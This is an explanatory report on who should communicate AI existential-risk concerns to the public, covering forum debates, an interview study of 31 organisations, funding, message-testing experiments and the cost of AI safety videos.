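# Whether AI safety communications should be done by professional communicators

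## The question and who does the work now

AI safety communication means explaining the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence to people outside the field, such as voters, journalists, lawmakers and people watching online videos. Many in the field worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. They disagree about who should do the explaining. Some favor professional communicators, such as press officers, journalists, campaigners, advertisers and video makers, while others would rather the public heard from the researchers themselves.

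Much of the argument takes place on two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good, and that provided a lot of early money and talent for AI safety. LessWrong is the rationalists' forum. Their community formed around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and favors long, explicit arguments. The EA Forum's topic page *Public communication on AI safety* lists well over a hundred posts, including "AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not" (2022) and "Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?" (2024).

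### Why the groups want a public at all

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a report from spring 2026, describes how for years most people in AI safety talked to researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly, and deliberately kept quiet elsewhere. They feared that publicity would set off a race to build the technology they were worried about. They had some grounds for this fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the worry about extinction to general readers, and it also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.

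The quiet approach has since lost a good deal of support. In a February 2026 survey by the Summit on Existential Security, AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, cites the survey and goes further, arguing that additional effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. Part of its evidence is that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group, have also turned to the public after decades of treating mass persuasion as a distraction. MIRI now has a communications team.

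Current politics make AI safety communication easier. Ben Cumming, head of communications at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders fighting on the same side.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that most people in the US, Europe and Australia already believe AI development is moving at a dangerous speed, but the issue isn't yet very important to them. He says politicians would act if voters cared more, because they dread being blamed for a disaster that somebody warned them about. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Nadel calls the distance between passive concern and active participation a "mobilization gap".

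If Wiblin and Nadel are right, that affects who should do the talking. Researchers know the danger best, so they are well suited to explaining it to people who don't know about it. Getting people to act when they already know and carry on as before is closer to a campaigner's work.

Not everyone accepts that a public campaign is a good idea. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that AI safety's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replied that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whichever organised constituencies take part will shape the result. Leicht's worry is partly about competence, so it also applies to groups that have already decided to go public, which still need people who can campaign well.

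### Five jobs and four positions

"Communications" covers several kinds of work that call for different people. A researcher who is bad at pitching stories to newspapers may be very good at speaking to a parliamentary committee, so whether to use a professional communicator could easily differ between rows of this table.

| Job | What the work consists of | Who counts as a professional |
|---|---|---|
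| Choosing audience and goal | Deciding whom to reach and what they should do afterwards | Campaign strategists, pollsters |
| Writing and testing messages | Drafting wordings and trying them on samples of the intended audience | Copywriters, advertisers, survey and focus-group researchers |
| Producing text or video | Turning the content into articles, graphics, films or posts | Journalists, editors, designers, video makers |
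| Running a press office | Pitching stories, answering reporters, preparing colleagues for interviews | Press officers, publicists |
| Speaking in public | Giving interviews, talks and briefings | Spokespeople, presenters, campaigners |

This report counts people as professional communicators if they come from a communications trade, whatever they know about AI. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that talks to the general public about existential risk, qualifies because he worked in television and video production for decades, though he says he knew nothing about AI until a couple of years ago. Most creators, meaning people who make videos or posts for their own online following, also qualify. They usually both produce and present their work.

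The opposite case is the campaigner who posts on LessWrong as Ishual, formerly a senior safety scientist in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's group. Ishual (2026) looks back on a year of briefing Canadian lawmakers for the campaign group ControlAI in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*. Ishual is a researcher-spokesperson, a researcher who also speaks to the media or the public, although giving more than 200 briefings arguably makes Ishual a professional communicator as well.

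People hold roughly four positions on how to divide the five jobs. Some want professionals to lead the work and to speak, as Cumming does for the Future of Life Institute. Some want professionals to choose the audience, test the wording and handle the press while researchers give the interviews. Others would keep researchers as the speakers but first give them media training in keeping to the message, handling hostile questions and knowing what not to say. And some think that researchers should say what they believe in plain words, and that most of the testing, training and press handling is unnecessary.

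ControlAI is close to that last view. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes a "straightforward pipeline" in which the group first gets people's attention and then tells them about the risk. But it gets ordinary people's attention with advertisements, which somebody has to write and place. Choosing plain speaking settles who talks and in what style, but most of the other jobs in the table still have to be done.

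A few proposals don't rely on specialists of either kind. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) sketches a membership group called Firebell. Members would endorse one short statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, then spread it however they like, such as over dinner, in letters to politicians, or by ringing bells outside AI labs. The statement has to be simple partly so that it doesn't change as it passes from person to person.

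### What 31 organisations' representatives described

*Communication by existential risk organizations* is the most detailed study of who does these jobs inside the organisations. The EA Forum listing dates it to 13 August 2024 and gives its author only as "Existential Risk Communication Project". It had 10 points and three comments when other posts on the same page had more than 200 points, which suggests that the forum's readers had little interest in the subject at the time.

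The Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, paid for the study and for a companion review of the academic literature on risk communication. The Project interviewed 31 representatives of organisations in the US, the UK and the EU, most of which worked mainly on AI.

The communications work they described was largely improvised. A minority of organisations had a real strategy, with a defined audience, some research into what that audience responds to, and measurable outcomes. Many others treated communication as a by-product of their research and left it to untrained staff whose main duties and expertise were in other areas. Between these two groups were organisations where senior people with unrelated backgrounds drew up a thin plan and hired contractors for particular pieces of work, such as explaining technical results to the public. Some organisations were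 happy with contractors, but others found that vetting and briefing each new one took up the time they had hoped to save.

When the Project asked about target audiences, many organisations gave some version of "reasonably intelligent, reasonably well-educated adults". The Project took this as a sign that they hadn't settled what they wanted to change, and so couldn't say whom they needed to reach. A group that wants a law passed, for example, might do better to aim at politically active constituents of legislators who already lean its way.

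Many organisations also had few experienced communicators to choose from, because they put great weight on a candidate's commitment to effective altruism or to the mission and advertised mainly inside effective altruist networks. Some early-career staff had never worked anywhere else. Respondents knew that their habits of speech could put outsiders off. Several talked about trying not to "use up weirdness points", a phrase that the Project noted outsiders may not understand.

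Message testing is the standard remedy for this, and many organisations said they wanted to run focus groups or surveys but lacked the money, time or staff. Many respondents tested their texts on relatives and friends instead. This is better than nothing, but it depends on staff correctly guessing which of them resemble the intended audience, and people who spend most of their working and social lives among effective altruists may find that hard to judge.

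Besides problems with money, some respondents said that colleagues disliked strategic communication itself because they saw it as opposed to seeking the truth.

The Project recommended that experienced professionals design and carry out communication strategies wherever an organisation can manage it. It advised organisations to name specific audiences and recruit more widely, and funders to pay for dedicated staff, training and audience research, perhaps through one research agency shared by many groups. It also favoured some kind of forum where organisations could swap experience and avoid duplicating work.

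The advice on recruiting came with a useful condition. If researchers supply the substance and the communicator's task is to get it across, a newcomer to the field can do the job and learn the subject along the way. If the role includes writing the reports, the person needs to know the subject already, and the organisation may have to hire from inside the community after all. (One commenter still worried about what outside hires would do to the content.)

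The general picture is believable because the interviewees were mostly admitting to weaknesses in their own organisations. The details are harder to assess. To protect confidentiality, the Project published no breakdown of the sample, and it mostly reported its findings as "many" or "some" without counts. The interviews also began with questions about day-to-day practice, which the Project conceded may have steered people towards practical problems and away from whether there was enough communication at all. A smaller group strongly believed that there wasn't, and that this was the main problem. The Project never measured output or reach, so it couldn't test that view, but it warned that spending on quality at the expense of quantity might backfire if the minority was right.

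A more important gap for the dispute over professionals is that the interviews can't show whether hiring one improves anything by itself. The organisations that took communication seriously were more likely to employ trained communicators, but they also tended to have clearer goals, which the Project thought lead to good communication plans. The interviews do show that, in 2024, few of these groups had seriously tested hiring professionals.

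### Staff and money since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the interviews, so it is hard to say how many AI safety organisations now have a trained press officer. Funding is better documented, and the largest known sum for professional communicators has gone to people outside those organisations.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms to cover AI companies and AI policy. According to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, the centre has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. In October 2026 the centre had 12 staff and pledged to spend $10 million on mainstream and independent coverage of AI by the end of 2027, as reported by Tani (2026) in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Reporters are professional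 communicators, but an independent reporter has no obligation to write favourably about safety groups, so funding one is very different from hiring a publicist. It also isn't obvious that the shortage is in journalism. In a November 2025 review that Manifund reproduces, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the area needed more investment, given how much technology reporting there already is.

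Funders have also taken to creators, through the eight-week Frame Fellowship and a bootcamp in Berkeley that Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes.

Money for message testing looks much scarcer. In early December 2025, Nadel was seeking $52,747 on a crowdfunding site to test experimentally which messages get people to act on AI risk. With 15 days left, the project had raised nothing. The request was about 0.2% of what Tarbell has received. One proposal is weak evidence about a whole field, but it fits what the interviewees had said the year before.

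Some of the missing expertise has come from elsewhere. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that communication centred on existential risk has failed to produce sustained mobilisation. One of its four authors works at Blue State, a campaigning agency, and two work at the Seismic Foundation, which polls the public about AI. The coordination that the 2024 interviewees wanted has also begun. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped to start, brings together more than 50 organisations. One of its five workstreams is to develop campaigns using messaging "proven to move people from concern to action". Its members' interests extend well beyond existential risk, so their shared messages may cover other issues too.

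Election money has grown faster than any of this. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that AI safety political action committees, which raise and spend money to influence elections, had become major funders in the US midterms. Leading the Future, the industry-backed committee that started with more than $100 million, reported no new donations in the previous quarter.

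Very little of the new wealth seems to reach groups that rely on volunteers. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup from late November, calls grassroots advocacy, along with "comms advocacy", arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety given its urgency and potential. Vael Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and most of the organisations wrote their own entries, which nobody has independently checked, so the roundup is partly an appeal for money. Gates also thinks these groups plan small because they have long been short of money, and that they now pass up things they could do. PauseAI, which organises volunteers to campaign for a halt to AI development, was open about its own funding position in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. A commenter on that post asked how the group was telling local organisers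 that it had money only until October.

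## The arguments for professionals and for researchers

### Skill

The usual argument for hiring professionals is that reaching people who aren't already interested is a separate skill, which most AI safety researchers lack and can't easily learn alongside their research. If this is right, someone else should do much of the communication.

One EA Forum commenter reported receiving nine AI safety emails in a week, averaging 2,699 words, most of them full of links to longer pieces. The commenter admired the emails and wouldn't have changed them. But a voter with a few minutes to spare won't read them, and people who enjoy long arguments often don't notice that getting a complex idea across in 30 seconds is a skill, one that advertisers use for a living.

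A member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to get these risks into public debate, made a similar point from experience and called public communication "a craft". A poor article, or one by somebody without the right contacts, probably won't be published, and if it is, it probably won't convince many readers. Even after famous figures such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bostrom had sought publicity for the danger, a typical news outlet was running only a few pieces on it a year, compared with dozens or hundreds on climate. That was before chatbots put AI on front pages, so it isn't much of a guide to how hard it is to get published now.

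Climate campaigners already have some of the tools needed for this. *Messages, frames and messengers* describes Britain Talks Climate, a project that sorts the British public into seven groups by their core values and studies what moves each group and whom it trusts. The project shares its results for free, along with training, and bodies from the UN's climate science panel to local councils have used it. AI safety has no equivalent, and according to the post, its communicators "are largely guessing".

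How much harm a bad guess does is less clear. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all on the first attempt. A failed attempt teaches them something about the subject, which makes the next attempt harder. If that is right, a group should get professional help before it says anything. But the Observatory's member thought that a first bad article does little damage, because it won't convince enough people to matter, and that this leaves room to experiment.

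Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for briefing lawmakers, argues that persuasion is "literally the easiest step" and that the hard parts are getting attention, giving information and finding something for each person to do. He says most people and most politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction, and once they hear it they care, because they want to stay alive. (This is compatible with Wiblin's claim that most people already find AI development dangerously fast, since they can believe that without having heard about extinction.) Alfour thinks other groups' concern with respectability, which they see as professionalism, has mostly been a way to avoid mentioning extinction.

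This objection to professional communicators is weaker than it first appears, because two of the bottlenecks Alfour identifies, attention and action, are problems that communications professionals work on. But if almost any honest wording will do, the objection does count against spending much on message testing.

Commenters doubted that persuasion is so easy. One thought that hearing about the risk might be enough to get a politician to sign a vague statement, but that legislators would have to accept the whole view of AI behind a law before they passed one that stopped companies from making a lot of money. Alfour answered that ControlAI wants a series of public political acts, each harder than the last. People also disagree about what to say first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* rejects the opening that ControlAI relies on. A survey or experiment could help settle the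 question.

An EA Forum post from spring 2023 took a middle position. It argued that AI safety people should appear on any news outlet that would have them. Speakers should know the subject, and some media training would help, but they needn't be highly trained. The post argued that the public knows almost nothing about the subject and so won't notice a small technical mistake, and that one bad interview matters little if several good ones follow. Its author also guessed that fewer than a quarter of news pieces would be hostile. Since then the AI industry has begun to spend heavily on elections, so speakers should probably expect rougher treatment.

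### Discipline

A former physicist who now works on messaging at ControlAI takes that rougher treatment for granted. In an early 2026 post, the physicist argues that AI researchers who speak in public should keep to their subject, because people listen to them for what they know. According to the physicist, a researcher who also posts opinions on a heated political issue will lose part of the audience and give opponents something to use against everyone who worries about AI, while changing hardly anyone's mind about the issue.

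The post calls such a speaker a "Professional", meaning someone with expertise to protect, which is nearly the opposite of a professional communicator. Its advice amounts to media training for researchers, and it gives no reason to replace them. A researcher asked about immigration can say that it's outside their expertise, and listeners will respect the answer, but a campaigner with no particular expertise would find that harder.

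As a caution, the physicist cites a public conversation between Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI. To show how powerful persuasion can be, Hinton said that you can get people to invade the Capitol just by talking to them. Sanders probably didn't disagree, but he left a long silence and changed the subject.

Professional communicators can lack discipline too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired John Sherman, the former television producer, as its director of public engagement. Transformer reported that the center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

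Several commenters on the ControlAI post doubted that keeping quiet about one's politics works. One argued that audiences are very good at guessing a speaker's politics and that media training can't reliably hide them. This commenter preferred openness. For example, a doctor could say that any large gathering carries some risk of infection, then add, as a citizen, that a particular protest is worth the risk. The commenter also said that experts who present themselves as neutral aren't very popular or influential at the moment.

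Another commenter replied that experts lost their standing because they *didn't* keep to their subject, as when doctors excused protests that broke Covid rules. The first commenter thought the problem was that some experts had talked as if the risk of infection depended on whether the cause was just. Both accept that experts damaged their own standing during the pandemic, but they disagree about whether staying silent or speaking candidly would have prevented it.

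Someone else suggested that partisanship might be harmless if some AI safety experts joined each side. The physicist answered that most researchers aren't well known enough for this to work, because a listener may only ever hear one of them. The physicist thought it would be better to recruit established influencers of many political persuasions and let the researchers stay out of partisan politics.

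In Washington it may be too late for anyone to look neutral. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht expects policymakers to ask their aides about the safety advocates they meet, and thinks the answers will often undermine any claim to be offering neutral information. At about the time of the ControlAI post, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, publicly named effective altruism as an enemy. A disciplined speaker can do little more than avoid making this worse.

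### Accuracy

One worry about hiring outsiders is that they will get things slightly wrong. A commenter on the 31-interview study expected that communicators from outside AI safety and effective altruism would leave messages "subtly altered in frustrating ways". The commenter didn't explain why, but the reasoning is probably that arguments about AI risk depend on distinctions that seem unnecessary to newcomers, who will remove them.

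According to the study, the answer depends on how much freedom the communicator has, and distance from the field can even help when researchers supply the content. Outsiders notice jargon that insiders overlook, and they may better understand how the audience thinks. For work with policymakers, knowing how policymakers work can matter more than knowing how the organisation does.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement, had worked out a fuller version of the worry years before. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compares the spread of an idea to the game of Telephone, in which children whisper a message down a line and it comes out garbled. Fidelity is how much of the idea, including its qualifications, survives the trip. Vaughan judges a channel by four things:

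- how many ideas it has room for
- how much nuance it can carry
- whether the setting lets people change their minds
- whether the speaker gets feedback and can adjust

A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation in person does well on all four. So the Centre moved away from mass media and towards books, podcasts and meetings.

Vaughan's main example is earning to give, the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. The full argument, which considers questions such as who would otherwise have taken the job, filled a 15-page paper in a philosophy journal. Newspapers turned it into headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan thinks such coverage may do lasting harm, because people who dislike a crude version of an idea are harder to persuade later.

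But William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote that paper, also helped present the idea to the press, and the qualifications were still lost. Vaughan's four tests apply to channels, whoever is speaking, so a press officer who gets a researcher onto a two-hour podcast may do more for accuracy than a researcher who posts on Twitter every day.

*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, by a campaigner with more than six years' experience using social media for social change, accepts most of Vaughan's model but rejects the conclusion that organisations should stay off social media. The campaigner argues that people there will hear about the ideas anyway, from somebody who may have missed the point, and compares this to meeting someone who knows you only from a mutual acquaintance's description. The argument seems stronger for AI than for effective altruism, because so many people are already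 talking about AI.

Some misunderstandings also do more harm than others. A reader who takes earning to give too literally may choose the wrong career, but one who hears that AI will be enormously powerful and misses the warning about its dangers may decide to build it. Critics of early AI safety outreach think something like this has already happened.

A trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory is a good test of what shortening does. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without human guidance, on tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of the time. The shortened versions below are invented for illustration.

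Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. People with AI tended to get further through the procedures. In an analysis added afterwards, the team estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.62.

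A fair one-sentence summary might be "AI models from mid-2025 didn't significantly help novices complete virus-related laboratory tasks, but very few people completed them with or without AI, and those with AI tended to get further." That is too long for a headline, but it could be cut in the following ways.

| Shorter version | What it loses |
|---|---|
| "AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether novices completed virus-related laboratory tasks." | How few people finished, and the signs of partial progress |
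| "AI doesn't help novices in the biology lab." | Also the age of the models, the comparison with internet users, and the difference between "no significant difference" and "no help" |
| "AI can't help amateurs make bioweapons." | Also the fact that these were stand-in tasks in a single trial; a finding about a few models has turned into a claim about what AI can ever do |
| "AI makes amateurs 40% better at virus work." | The main result, the fact that the estimate came afterwards, and a range that includes no benefit at all |

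The last two versions come from the same trial but would lead readers to opposite conclusions. A looser summary, that AI doesn't help novices with biology, would also contradict *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), released the same month. In that study, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to more than 17%.

Some of the lost qualifications could be kept in a few words. "From mid-2025" takes only two, and it matters a great deal because models have improved so much since. The exact range around the 1.4 estimate can go. The 31-interview study proposed that researchers hand over the content at the start, but they also need to see the final wording, because deciding which qualifications to keep takes knowledge of the subject. A researcher working alone, though, might well have kept them all and produced a paragraph that nobody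 reads.

### Honesty and credibility

Some people distrust professional communication even when every sentence in it is accurate. Salamon (2021), in *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*, distinguishes protecting one's honour from managing PR. People who protect their honour keep to a fixed standard, such as always paying their debts, and want others to know that they do. People who manage PR try to predict what will upset somebody and avoid saying it. Salamon thinks that managing PR reinforces people's fears and discourages them from saying anything at all. She also thinks it makes them nervously dependent on a "PR consultant", whereas they can judge for themselves whether they have kept to a standard.

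The post is very short and mostly asserts this. One later reviewer liked the distinction but wanted real cases from Salamon's own experience, and another thought the effect was probably real for many people but not a general fact. The argument also applies to only part of what professionals do, since editing a video or finding the right reporter for a story doesn't involve guessing who will take offence.

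The disagreement came up again in a LessWrong exchange about people put off by the rationalists. One participant thought the obvious solution was to hire PR people. Another objected that the more a group aims for good PR, the less "radical" honesty it can have. The first replied that honesty isn't the same as frankness, and that good PR doesn't require lying. The objector called this semantics, saying that PR still puts a filter between what you think is true and what you say.

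Leaving things out can harm people who are still working out what they think, even though it isn't lying. A third participant recalled that many complaints about PR in effective altruism were about people overstating how well particular charitable programmes worked. Comparing such programmes was one of the movement's main purposes, so the exaggeration damaged the work itself.

According to the 31-interview study, the distaste for strategic communication is understandable but incorrect, because ethical communication serves the audience as well as the speaker. This seems right as long as the strategy only decides what to put first, how to phrase it and where to publish it, and doesn't change the claim itself. A reasonable test is whether the speaker would make the same claim if asked directly in private.

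Researchers and policy experts can fail that test even when no publicists are involved. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* accuses "loads of people in this community" of cowardice in how they communicate, especially in policy work. Its example is SB 1047, a failed California bill that more or less would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The post's author had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction.

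Groups that pride themselves on plain speaking also get accused of dishonesty. A commenter on Alfour's post called ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes misleading, complained of cherry-picked statistics, and suspected that the real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading, said that a campaign page isn't written in "LessWrong English", and pointed to a longer report with the full arguments.

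Anton Leicht's concern about credibility in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* is mainly about movement builders. His premise is that few outsiders know the arguments for AI safety in detail. They will therefore judge the field by its most visible members, and opponents will blame the rest of the field for the worst excesses. Radical activists can help moderates, but only if people can tell the two apart, and shared funders make that difficult.

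Leicht also thinks that organisers can undermine existing support. In 2025, 99 US senators voted down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so partly because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If AI safety groups had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as manufactured.

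According to Transformer, Sherman's answer is to recruit "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. That might reduce the gap between speaker and audience, but Leicht's objection would still apply if opponents found out who had recruited the surrogates.

Respected researchers could still get professional support. One forum commenter argued that Yoshua Bengio has more influence than a large number of dedicated advocates, and pointed to AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the US vice president read. AI 2027 had a striking story and, the commenter presumed, a fair amount of press work, but most of the effort went into research.

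### Which jobs the arguments reach

Most of these arguments apply to only some of the five jobs, so two people can disagree about "professionals" while thinking of different work. The arguments conflict most over writing messages, where the argument from skill favours a copywriter and the argument from accuracy favours a researcher. Giving the researcher a veto over the copywriter's wording would largely satisfy both arguments. For public speaking, the argument from skill somewhat favours professionals when the audience is large, but the argument from expert credibility is strongest when the listener is an official.

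| Argument | Jobs it reaches | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outsiders is a separate skill | All five, though least clearly speaking in public | Use professionals |
| Most people simply haven't heard about the risk | Writing and testing messages | Test less, and put the effort into attention and action |
| Opinions on other subjects cost experts their credibility | Speaking in public; running a press office, which prepares the speakers | Train researchers |
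| Short versions lose qualifications | Writing and testing messages; producing text or video | Let researchers supply the content and approve the final wording |
| Managing PR leads people to hide what they think | Writing and testing messages; running a press office | Settle what is true and worth saying before asking how people will take it |
| Expert credibility is a main asset | Choosing audience and goal; speaking in public | Have researchers speak to officials, and keep them distinct from mass campaigns |

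## What polls and experiments show about messages and speakers

Discussions of the evidence often conflate three questions: which message works, which speaker people believe, and whether it helps to have a professional write the message. There is a fair amount of evidence about messages, much less about who should deliver them on AI, and apparently none about who should write them.

### Which messages move people

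The advice to talk less about extinction comes largely from Trippenbach and colleagues. They think warnings about extinction run into three psychological barriers. Reminders of death make people defensive. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very fast AI progress feel unreal. And they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

The research behind these barriers comes from other fields, such as cancer care and advertising, and the team acknowledges that it is only inferring that they apply to AI. One of its own examples also complicates the point about death. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 when the press covered teenage suicides linked to chatbots, even though those stories were also about death. The team explains that any parent can imagine losing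 a child, which suggests that personal relevance matters more than a reluctance to think about dying.

The team also draws on a June 2025 Seismic Foundation poll of about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about AI directly, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. According to the same paper, around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about losing control of AI, which is close to the share concerned about jobs.

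Existential risk came last in a separate test, which the team ran on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message scores zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, whatever their wording, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score. It came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes the finding as holding "across all demographics".

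This method only ranks messages against each other, so one would come last even if all 18 would get people to act. Each theme also had only three messages. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Unlucky wording could have lowered the average for existential risk too, although the team found that the theme mattered more than the style.

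A bigger problem is that people were judging messages, not acting on them. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to test Facebook adverts for local climate events on more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. People said they preferred polite invitations, but urgent instructions worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues gave a similar warning based on their own focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore not be the best one for getting people to sign a petition or write to a politician.

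The test gives some support to the advice to open with concrete harms, but the rest of the plan is conjecture. The team hopes that worries about jobs and children will lead governments to pass general measures, such as independent audits and safety testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risk. The test didn't examine whether this would happen, and the team accepts that campaigns could get no further than measures like age limits for chatbots.

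Better evidence on what moves people to act came in March 2026 from Social Change Lab, the research group that Nadel directs. It ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored highest, at 100, jobs scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

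Extinction ranked last in two tests that used different methods in different countries, which makes an unlucky choice of wording a less likely explanation. Jobs ranked first in America but did only moderately well in Britain, and the American test had no environmental theme. A British group that copied the American result would have chosen a mediocre message.

Groups that open with concrete harms can still talk about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Warnings about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. This is compatible with the other two results, because a message can change what people believe and still do little to get them to act.

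### Which speakers people believe

The messenger effect is the difference a speaker's identity makes to how people receive the same message. Researchers in health and environmental policy have studied it for decades. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, the companion review to the 31-interview study, reports that a warning's effect depends heavily on the speaker's credibility. People look for competence, fairness and a lack of bias. For example, they will be sceptical of a sound message about lung cancer if a tobacco company paid for it.

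The review also describes how a researcher named Renn divides arguments about risk. Arguments about technical facts mainly require clear information, while those about values or whether the institutions in charge deserve trust require dialogue. If this carries over to AI, researchers should have the clearest advantage in arguments about what a system can do. Technical expertise counts for less in arguments about whether to slow down a whole industry, which are largely about trust and values.

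These findings may not fully apply to AI safety groups. Most of the literature is about government agencies and doctors, who have legal authority or an existing relationship with their audience, while AI safety groups usually have neither.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite election studies going back to the 1940s in which the main influence on voters was talking in person with opinion leaders in their own communities. This finding fits Sherman's plan to recruit ordinary people as surrogates better than it fits relying on press officers or professors.

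There is little evidence specific to AI. In Seismic's poll, 42% of people thought that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do. It is unclear whether this distrust makes company heads less persuasive. Someone who distrusts AI companies might dismiss a chief executive's warning as marketing, or might find it unusually convincing because it seems to go against the company's interests.

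An experiment could separate the speaker's effect from the message's by giving everyone the same text and changing only the name and job attached to it, such as a scientist, a company head, a former employee, a politician or a celebrity. Nobody seems to have published one on AI risk. Ordinary before-and-after surveys can't separate the two effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard. Everybody attended the same event, so a change in their views could have come from the arguments, the speaker or the discussion.

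### What a minute of attention costs

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to do for AI safety videos what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. They estimated how much attention each YouTube or TikTok channel gets per dollar, using this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The last three terms are weights that the evaluator chooses:

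- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and somebody with more influence or more relevant talent counts for more.
- Qf is fidelity, here meaning how well a video gets its message across and how important that message is. The average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, counts as 1.
- Qm is how close the message is to what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 to 1.

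They then divided the result by the cost, including the value of the makers' unpaid time. For Miles, they estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. With an audience weight of 12 and the other two weights at 1, that becomes about 380 weighted minutes per dollar. They thought paying YouTube to promote a video buys about 8 unweighted minutes per dollar, not counting the cost of making the video.

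Miles replied with different numbers. The channel's true watch time was 46.4 million minutes, and guest videos on Computerphile, a computing channel, added an estimated 97.3 million. Miles also put the grants received at only about $300,000. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work. The result changes a great deal depending on which of these figures go in:

| Version | Minutes (millions) | Cost | Audience weight | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
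|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 | $1 million | 12 | 380 |
| With the audience weight given to Rational Animations, an animation channel | 31.6 | $1 million | 4 | 130 |
| Miles's own channel data | 46.4 | $1 million | 12 | 560 |
| Adding the Computerphile videos | 143.7 | $1 million | 12 | 1,700 |
| Counting only grants as costs | 143.7 | $300,000 | 12 | 5,700 |

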